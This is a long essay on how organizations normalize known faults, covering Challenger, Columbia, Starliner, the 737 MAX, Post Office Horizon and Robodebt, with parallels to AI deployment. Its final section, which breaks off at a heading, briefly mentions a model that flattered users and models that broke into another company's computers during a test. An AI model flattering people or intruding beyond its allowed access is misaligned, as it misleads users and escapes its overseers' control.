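After the February 1984 flight, NASA began defining an acceptable amount of damage. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. The margin was about 5 percent, and the design was not supposed to allow any such damage. On the April 1985 flight, gas removed nearly twice the calculated maximum from a ring. Managers said that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and that this ring had never sealed because a leak test before launch had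 been too gentle to expose the problem. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failed prediction for one kind of joint should have cast doubt on the prediction for the other kind.

The remedy was a leak test at higher pressure, but the test air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which could let hot gas reach them. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with ring problems in the booster's nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent. Engineers and managers on both sides knew about this effect but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the primary ring could seal.

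Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, came close to being a safety owner in the sense used here. He told the Commission that he had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness. He had imposed the launch constraint in July 1985 and could waive it. He took the constraint to mean that he had to present the latest damage at each review and show that it was still within past experience. But each damaged ring became part of that experience, so the standard loosened as the damage got worse. The Commission found that NASA's practice of tracking only anomalies outside its "data base" let major problems drop out of the reporting system.

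The record-keeping also failed. In December 1985 a Marshall director reportedly wanted to close problems open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a request to close the O-ring problem, giving 17 reasons, while he was still on the team trying to solve it. When Rogers asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the tracking system mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Challenger flew without a record of a waiver for the launch constraint. The managers above Mulloy did not know the constraint existed.

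### The night before the launch

On January 27 the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would spring back too slowly to follow the opening joint. In a bench test at 100°F, a ring had stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F.

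The Rogers Commission used testimony to reconstruct what happened next. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation against launching, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call for what was meant to be five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Their senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation.

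Lund said afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This reversal probably decided the matter, because when evidence is too thin to prove either safety or danger, the side with the burden of proof loses. The engineers had few data, and Roger Boisjoly, who had studied the damaged rings most closely, admitted that he could not put a number on his concern.

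The participants compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, and among those they saw no clear pattern. A manager could have graphed all the flights that evening, including the undamaged ones, and seen that damage was more common on colder flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had heat damage in the kind of joint that later failed, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff was chosen after looking at the results.

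Nobody with authority over the whole launch heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report it upward. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about a storm that might prevent ships from recovering the booster parachutes, but he did not mention the O-rings. He later explained that the matter belonged to his level and had been resolved there. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it. He was outside the launch chain and told nobody either.

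### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

Vaughan set out her theory of the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the Challenger launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the account that she and later writers developed. Production pressure discourages caution and gradually shifts the burden of proof onto the people who urge it. Earlier successes then seem to show that they were wrong. "Structural secrecy" keeps information from those who need it, even if nobody hides anything, because work is divided among groups and people summarize for their superiors. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Marshall's project office received an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a concern. Headquarters later received a single chart on the issue that did not mention temperature.

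Vaughan argued that the managers followed their rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. She rejected what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" view, in which managers weigh the risk of breaking a safety rule against the benefit and knowingly choose the risk. Much of the testimony supports her account. Mulloy imposed the constraint himself, and in August 1985 he and his colleagues gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage and their conclusion that it was safe to keep flying, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were hiding a gamble.

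The Commission was less forgiving. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes its conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. Mulloy's late call to Aldrich makes it hard to see him as blameless, since he raised the parachutes but not a contractor's warning about losing the shuttle. The call can also be read as an example of structural secrecy, because only the storm, and not the cold, broke a written launch guideline and so had a recognized route to higher management.

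The two readings are closer than they look, because a manager who sincerely believes something can still be at fault if a reasonable person in that job would have checked it. Whether Mulloy was sincere does matter for designing an owner's job. If he was gambling, NASA needed a more honest manager or stiffer penalties. If he believed his own charts, a replacement with the same charts and the same deadline might well have done the same, and NASA needed someone with different information and no deadline. Several managers at two organizations reached the same conclusion over several years, which makes the second explanation more persuasive, although people testifying after a disaster have every reason to describe themselves as sincere.

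Hindsight makes it harder to judge the managers fairly. They received the warnings over nine years, mixed with worries about many other parts, whereas an inquiry collects them in one chapter, where they look overwhelming. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Feynman told Boisjoly that any proof the seals would fail in the cold would have been wrong about five of them, since most of the joints held on the morning of the accident.

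### Foam strikes before Columbia

The insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank tended to break off during launch. On January 16, 2003, a piece struck Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke apart as it reentered the atmosphere on February 1, killing its seven crew members.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes another specification that allowed no damage. The tank was to shed no debris that could endanger the shuttle, and designers built the heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300, and debris caused damage on every later flight. Shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents, and people gradually came to regard foam damage as a maintenance job between flights.

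Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. When one came off in 1983, NASA declared an in-flight anomaly, which a named office had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. The office responsible for the shuttle itself repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly, but no office was required to stop the foam from coming off. After another loss in 1992, two offices opened separate anomalies. One closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the other decided that the foam was not a safety issue. These conclusions conflicted, but both cleared the next launch, and the tank kept shedding foam even though each office had done its assigned job.

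The clearest near miss came in 1988, when debris from a booster gouged the shuttle Atlantis in 707 places and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie behind the missing tile. Mission Control had told the Atlantis crew to inspect the damage in flight with a camera on the robot arm. Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, and managers did not have the crew look for damage by other means.

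On October 7, 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of bipod foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off during shuttle flight STS-112 and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had for every bipod loss it had noticed until then. The program's requirements board, under shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, instead gave the tank office an "action", an instruction to find the cause and propose a fix. An action did not have to be finished before the next launch. Its due date slipped until after Columbia's planned return, and nobody discussed it at Columbia's readiness review because the program's rules did not require it.

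The tank office's manager told the next readiness review that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk", partly because foam had never caused serious damage. The headquarters safety office put the chance of avoiding another bipod foam loss at 99 percent. The Board later found that foam had come off the left ramp on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA was planning ten launches in less than 16 months. The chance of at least one more foam loss in ten flights was about 10 percent if the rate was 1 percent per flight, but about 65 percent if the rate was 10 percent.

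Those ten launches led up to February 19, 2004, the date for delivering Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. NASA had overspent on the station and needed to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior officials told investigators that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the Board believed the workforce. A long delay after STS-112 would have made NASA miss the Node 2 date and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. The Board concluded that these concerns appeared to have influenced the decision not to declare an anomaly.

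### Requests for pictures

After the foam hit Columbia, engineers wanted to know how badly it had damaged the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts' group, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to explore getting pictures from secret military systems, and Hale agreed. Formal procedures for such requests had long existed, but people had rarely used them, according to a NASA case study (2011). Page's request was the first of three, and the Board's text, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists at least eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage.

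According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the chair of the mission management team ended the effort to get the pictures after asking around and finding nobody with a formal requirement for them. Spaceflight Now reported that transcripts of the team's meetings show its members never discussed the requests. Several people wanted the pictures, but none of them had the recognized power to insist, and the chair treated the lack of an owner for the request as a reason to drop it.

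Furniss reported in Flight International that Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome. That uncertainty does not excuse the decision, because managers cannot judge whether a rescue is possible until they know the crew needs one.

### What two disasters cannot tell us

The Board adopted Vaughan's phrase for the history of the foam, and the eighth chapter of its report says the decisions about foam and O-rings followed "identical trajectories". NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) states that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. The flight records are stronger evidence than the Board's endorsement. Investigators could check people's memories against dated memos, briefing charts and tracking entries, which is why inquiries are good at showing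 how a fault came to seem normal.

They cannot show how often such a process ends in disaster. Let D stand for normalization of deviance, or drift for short, and A for an accident. Inquiries begin with accidents and look back for drift, so they estimate P(D|A), the chance of finding drift where there has been an accident. An organization that discovers drift in its own work needs P(A|D), the chance that it will lead to an accident. By Bayes' rule,

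P(A|D) = P(D|A) × P(A) / P(D).

Suppose that drift preceded every accident and that one organization in a hundred has an accident in a given decade. If 10 percent of organizations drift, a drifting organization has a 10 percent chance of an accident in that decade, but if 80 percent drift, the chance is only 1.25 percent. Accident inquiries would find the same thing in both cases. Estimating the share of all organizations that drift requires studying organizations where nothing has gone wrong, and those organizations rarely let outsiders see their records.

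Even at NASA, the fault usually did not cause an accident. By the Rogers Commission's list, 12 of the 24 flights before Challenger came back with eroded O-rings or signs that hot gas had passed one, and all 12 landed safely. Six of the seven flights now known to have lost foam from the left bipod ramp also landed safely. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the pressures characteristic of drift in every industry examined, from rail to healthcare. If drift is that common, finding it is reason to investigate a fault but does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

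### Taking waivers away from the program

The Board doubted that grief would keep NASA careful for more than a few years, so it proposed giving certain decisions to different people. Board member Stephen Turcotte told Flight International that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The Board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, calls for an independent technical authority with "complete control" over technical requirements and waivers to them. Its engineers would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and they would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board wanted headquarters to fund the authority directly so that a program manager could not cut its budget. A separate safety organization would have its own money and line authority over safety staff at every level.

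These powers match the decisions that had gone wrong. An independent engineer would have ruled on the 1983 waiver of the backup requirement and on whether the STS-112 foam loss was an anomaly. Mulloy would have needed outside agreement before launching with the O-ring problem unsolved. The proposal applies less clearly to the pictures of Columbia in flight, because control over requirements before launch does not obviously include the right to demand a photograph after it.

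NASA quickly drew up a plan for reform. The plan (NASA, 2004) describes exchanges with the Navy's nuclear propulsion and SUBSAFE submarine safety programs, and a team that reviewed 193 of the Board's recommendations, observations and findings to see which applied beyond the shuttle. The agency made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated his power over particular systems to engineers called warrant holders. Within a few years NASA had moved much of this authority into the engineering departments of its field centers, under the center directors.

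That kept the authority outside the program manager's chain of command and closer to people who knew the hardware, but it also gave the authority to centers that depend on large programs for work and jobs. In 1986 Lucas, a center director, had a line of information separate from the launch chain. He heard that the problem was settled and did not pursue it. A second line of command helps only if the people in it hear the disagreement unfiltered and have a duty to act on it.

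In comments written before the shuttle flew again in July 2005 and published by SpaceRef, some of the first reviewers argued that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying and had missed opportunities to fix deeper habits. They conceded that they had the advantage of hindsight. On the July flight, a large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle. This time NASA treated the near miss as a warning, and the next shuttle did not launch for almost a year.

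The approval of that next flight, in 2006, directly tested the new arrangement. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching because of remaining foam hazards. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, and the flight ended safely. Unlike in 1986, the dissent reached the top of the agency, and the person who accepted the risk did so openly, under his own name. But the technical authority could not stop the launch, so it had less than the "complete control" over waivers that the Board had asked for.

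### Starliner

In June 2024 two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the space station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time the crew could not fully control its movement. The crew and Mission Control recovered enough thrusters to dock. NASA eventually sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Starliner had also experienced thruster problems on both of its earlier, uncrewed flights.

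NASA published its Starliner investigation in February 2026. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the finding that "persistent proximity to launch over several years" caused stress and fatigue and restricted efforts to reduce risk. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). Managers before the Columbia accident had worked toward one distant date, whereas Starliner's teams were always about to launch and had no natural moment to stop and redesign something.

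The investigators found that the roles of Boeing, NASA's commercial crew program and its space station program overlapped, which left it unclear who had authority. NASA staff outside the crew program felt shut out of critical decisions, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Both complaints can be true when many people can comment and nobody is sure who decides. Staff also saw the leaders of the program and of Boeing as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent.

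The Starliner contract created a problem that the Columbia reforms were not designed for. NASA owned the shuttle, but it bought Starliner flights as a service at a fixed price and left much of the engineering to Boeing. Isaacman said this arrangement had left the agency without enough knowledge of the capsule to certify it confidently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The propulsion system was supposed to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures, but it could not. The flaw had existed since early in development, and nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight. Even an engineer with complete control over waivers cannot refuse one for a flaw that nobody has found. The benefits department that uses an outside vendor's model is in much the same position.

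NASA again got the classification wrong. Its rules define a "Type A mishap", the most serious category, partly as one that costs at least $2 million. Isaacman estimated that the Starliner flight exceeded that threshold a hundredfold, yet the agency did not apply the label until 2026. He counted the delay among the leadership failures and blamed "programmatic advocacy" that exceeded reasonable bounds.

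Isaacman was criticizing decisions made before he took office, and he had twice flown on the rival SpaceX capsule, so his characterizations deserve some caution. But the investigation began and finished under his predecessors, and Boeing said that changes it had already made aligned with the findings. The investigation is also useful because full inquiries into flights that everyone survived are rare.

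The outcome was better than Columbia's partly because NASA spent months studying the damaged capsule and then decided not to bring the astronauts home in it. During the descent without a crew, another thruster failed and left one system unable to tolerate a further failure, but the capsule landed. Anyone who had wanted the crew aboard could cite that landing as proof that it would have been safe, just as managers in 1985 had cited boosters that came back with burned O-rings.

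## Inquiries into Boeing, the UK Post Office and Australian welfare debts

Inquiries have examined how Boeing handled faults in an airliner's flight controls, how the UK Post Office handled faults in its accounts, and how an Australian welfare agency handled faults in its debt notices. In all three cases, staff raised the problem long before anyone stopped the system. The reasons for the delay and the remedies differ from case to case.

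A known fault can persist for any of three reasons, and naming an owner solves only the first. The first is missing ownership, where nobody has the job of dealing with the fault. In the benefits department, this would happen if nobody had to compare complaints before and after a vendor's update. The second is ownership without power, where the person with that job cannot stop the system. An example would be a manager who reported the assistant's wrong answers every month but could not pause it. The third is suppression, where someone who could stop the system keeps the evidence from people who would object, as a director would by cutting the wrong answers from the minister's briefing.

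### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

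*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, covers the program's history. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harsher judgments therefore deserve some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's emails and from interviews with Boeing managers.

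MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. The original version could move it by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds and in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not then analyze what the more powerful version would do if a sensor or other part failed. A few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

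Boeing's staff had already found much of what later went wrong. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding, in almost the same words, in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It apparently never told the FAA because no rule required it to. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When someone raised another question about faulty sensor data in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting that month decided against a redesign, partly because MCAS was "small in comparison" with other systems that would react to a failed sensor. That description was more reasonable for the 0.6-degree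 version of MCAS, which Boeing had replaced almost three months earlier.

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military refueling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

The FAA was supposed to provide an independent check, but it had delegated much of this work to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was handling 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. Some Boeing employees served as "authorized representatives", paid by Boeing to check designs on the FAA's behalf. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was one of them, and did not pass the concern to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". The FAA at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed both approvals to Boeing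 in the last few months before certifying the aircraft in March 2017.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and Southwest had 200 firm orders. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing told the House Committee that it had told the FAA about the redesign many times, and some FAA staff saw the new version in test flights. But an international review found that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The FAA's process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

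Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, seemed to be the person who should have pieced the information together. He described himself as responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification, but no engineers reported directly to him. "[N]one of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. He approved the MCAS redesign and later told investigators that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the "catastrophic" simulator result.

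Teal had the title and the power to refuse the redesign, but the failure was still mainly one of missing ownership, because nobody was required to compare the program's new authority with the old safety analysis and the simulator results. Having someone else approve the redesign would have changed little unless that person also received the test findings and had staff to examine them. Requiring a new failure analysis whenever a program's authority increased would have helped more.

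Boeing's handling of a second MAX fault was closer to suppression. An alert was meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing reported the problem to its software supplier in August 2017, then decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, and an authorized representative agreed to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the first crash it had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The manual it gave Lion Air, the airline in that crash, still described the alert as working. The FAA said its safety rules did not require the alert, although Boeing had to install a working one because it was part of the approved design. A named group had examined the fault and chosen a date for the repair, so a record of who owned the fault would have looked satisfactory.

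The airline missed a warning too. On the same aircraft's previous flight, MCAS activated wrongly, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch off power to the stabilizer. The captain reported the warning messages but did not mention the switches that had saved the flight, so the next crew did not learn how to deal with the problem.

Barkett and colleagues treat the MAX as a case of normalized deviance. They emphasize how independent oversight erodes as a regulator gradually comes to trust the company instead of checking it, and they see a parallel in AI developers that define and run the evaluations meant to restrain them. The comparison with the shuttle is less exact because the MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash, so Boeing did not have years of damaged but successful flights to reassure it. Boeing still relied on a safety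 assessment that no longer matched the aircraft, and the same can happen when a vendor gives an AI system new tools after its last review.

### Post Office Horizon

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Britain's post office branches from around 2000. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. If Horizon showed more cash than was in the till, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference. It also had its own investigators and could bring criminal charges. About 1,000 people were prosecuted, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands more faced suspension or lost their contracts.

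The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show illusory losses. Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log of recurring problems. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), the High Court examined the log and other technical records and found that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls. According to the judgment, a Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that one bug had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks. Support staff were familiar with the bug, but a subpostmaster who encountered it saw only missing money and could not look at the log.

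In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office admitted to a mindset that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems came from user error or dishonesty. It also said that its senior managers in Horizon's early days understood little about information technology, and that it regretted relying on Fujitsu. This sounds like missing ownership, because the Post Office did not understand its own system and Fujitsu, which supplied it, did not decide whom to prosecute.

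That mindset also made the fault hard to discover. Suppose that in a year 20 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal money, and that Horizon wrongly shows a similar shortfall at 10 other branches. Horizon is right about 99.9 percent of branches, yet a third of the people with shortfalls are innocent. An investigator who assumes that software errors are impossible can never learn this, because by Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Every complaint will seem to come from another thief. Convictions then appear to confirm that the system works, although they may rest on the same faulty data. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the accused rarely had access to any.

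Harm usually forces an organization to respond, as the loss of a shuttle did at NASA. The Post Office instead received money whenever a subpostmaster paid a false shortfall. The people harmed were outside the organization, which recorded them as debtors or criminals.

Ignorance explains only part of what happened. In 2010 Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that wider knowledge of the bug could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. In 2013 the Post Office took a sensible step toward ownership by starting a weekly call to collect information about Horizon problems in one place. Within weeks, Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the company, warned that he had heard of an instruction to shred minutes of a call.

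Sir Wyn Williams, chairman of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, concluded that a number of senior Post Office employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that the first version of Horizon was capable of error. He also found that Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew that its replacement, introduced in 2010, could show illusory gains and losses. Payne (2025) quotes the finding that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people. The first volume of the inquiry's report is mainly about the human impact and compensation, so it does not settle how responsible each executive was.

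The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters for the remedy. If executives should have known but didn't, the remedy was someone to bring them Fujitsu's error log and explain it, whereas if they knew, it was someone outside their control who could give the log to the courts. The evidence about the trials makes the Post Office the clearest example of suppression among the three cases. A more powerful Horizon owner might have made matters worse if they reported to the same executives and their duties included defending the prosecutions.

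### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that demanded money from Australian welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, the scheme could divide the annual figure evenly across the year and treat the result as proof of what the person had earned.

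Averaging works only for people with steady incomes. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost the job and received benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging treats them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, their entitlement drops by A$450 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights, which produces a debt of A$5,850 for someone who owes nothing. As with Horizon, the accused person had to prove the computer wrong, sometimes by finding payslips several years old.

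The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Holmes, 2023) traces how warnings that it was unlawful to calculate debts by averaging income moved between two departments. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with that law. Early in 2015, Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the minister for Social Services, that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet shortly afterwards said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

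Later warnings fared little better:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, so no higher and more public tribunal considered the question |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful | Social Services left the advice in draft |
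| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The lawyers at Social Services were responsible for the legal question but had no power over the scheme. They could advise, but Human Services ran the computers and sent the letters, and it could point out that the law was another department's job. An AI reviewer is in a similar position when their comments go to the person who wants to deploy the system. Giving the lawyers the right to block the scheme until someone resolved their objection would have addressed this problem.

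But some people could have stopped Robodebt. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who led Human Services, knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell had called the omission an oversight. Holmes also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared, a finding he rejects. In 2017 officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints about the scheme. The lawyers had ownership without power, and people above them suppressed the problem. Those people had a reason not to ask about it, since the government was counting on the money the scheme would recover.

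The delay was expensive. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The inquiries suggest that the remedy depends on who knew about the fault and whether any of them had the right to stop the system.

| Failure | Typical evidence | Remedy |
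|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership | Different people hold pieces of the problem, and nobody has to combine them | Name an owner, send them the test results and complaints, and require a new assessment after each major change |
| Ownership without power | Someone objects repeatedly, and the system continues unchanged | Give that person the right to pause the system, or send unresolved objections to someone who can |
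| Suppression | Someone with the right to stop the system knows of the fault and tells outsiders that it works | Give an independent body direct access to the records, and require disclosure to the people affected |

An owner who knows about a fault and continues anyway may not be suppressing it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's shuttle boosters, described much of the O-ring damage to headquarters and apparently believed that it was safe to keep flying. His briefings are better evidence than his beliefs because an organization can check them more easily. An outside opinion is needed whether an owner is suppressing a fault or has sincerely come to accept it as normal, but punishing a sincere owner may teach the next one to write less down.

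One of these failures can also lead to another. If nobody owns a fault for several years, the person who then takes charge inherits a history of wrong debts or wrongful convictions, and admitting the fault means admitting all of them. The Post Office had more to lose from an honest answer in 2013 than in 2000. This is a reason to assign ownership before launch, when an owner has less to lose by reporting bad news.

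Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules or accountability mechanisms are enough by themselves, because normalization often happens while people are following the rules. The MAX supports this view, since in an unfinished review after the first crash the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". Barkett and colleagues recommend that organizations answer safety objections in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. Robodebt is a reason to add a deadline, because without one Social Services could leave an inconvenient answer in draft indefinitely.

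### A review of 33 studies

Three scandals with public inquiries are no better than two shuttle accidents for estimating how often known faults lead to harm. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) assembled a broader collection in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. In February 2021 they searched four academic databases for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", and had 147 papers after removing duplicates. They kept 33 about safety in high-risk industries, including healthcare, oil and gas, rail and aviation. They excluded papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters, and another 20 whose full text they could not get.

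One of the researchers then coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven factors:

- Risk normalization, in which people gradually stop noticing a danger.
- Production pressure.
- Badly designed procedures or workplaces, which make shortcuts seem necessary.
- Leadership, especially managers who tolerate shortcuts or take them themselves.
- Culture, meaning a group's shared values and expectations.
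- A lack of negative consequences after earlier deviations.
- The organization's pre-emptive response, or how well it detects and learns from warnings.

Sedlar and colleagues combine these into a cycle in which each shortcut that does no visible harm becomes the starting point for the next. Some examples in their review resemble the benefits department's situation. Australian train drivers on some routes saw warning signals so often that the signals lost much of their meaning. In one hospital, the online system for reporting incidents was so slow and awkward that staff stopped reporting common problems. Another study in the review found that food-industry workers often had high personal responsibility but little control over their work.

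The review is useful as a list of things to look for but weak evidence about what causes normalization or how common it is. Twenty-one of the papers used secondary data, and many of the rest were case studies. (The review counts 13 others, which would make 34.) Several of the healthcare papers analyzed malpractice claims, so they began with patients who had already been harmed. The team did not assess the studies' quality, arguing that the usual tools do not suit conceptual papers and case studies. They call their model preliminary and untested.

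The consistency across sectors that Barkett and colleagues cite is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search selected papers that already used the idea. A hospital or railway where staff reported and fixed anomalies promptly was unlikely to appear. The factors also were not equally common across sectors. Risk normalization appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but in only three of the 14 on healthcare, where production pressure appeared in 11. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that healthcare workers may discuss such risks less openly, though the researchers may have asked different questions in each sector.

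The researchers also excluded settings without an obvious physical danger, such as finance and retail, because they expected people's motives there to differ. That leaves out cases like Horizon and Robodebt, and much of the office work that organizations now give to AI. Ownership is not one of the seven factors, although leadership comes close, and the researchers say they cannot recommend specific interventions. The review gives an organization deciding whether to appoint a safety owner a sensible list of pressures the owner will face, but no estimate of whether the appointment will help.

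## AI developers' own incident reports

Most of what outsiders know about failures inside AI companies comes from the companies' own reports. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures in which staff noticed something odd before the harm occurred. In 2025 it released a model that flattered its users, and in 2026 its models broke into another company's computers during a test.

### The update that flattered users

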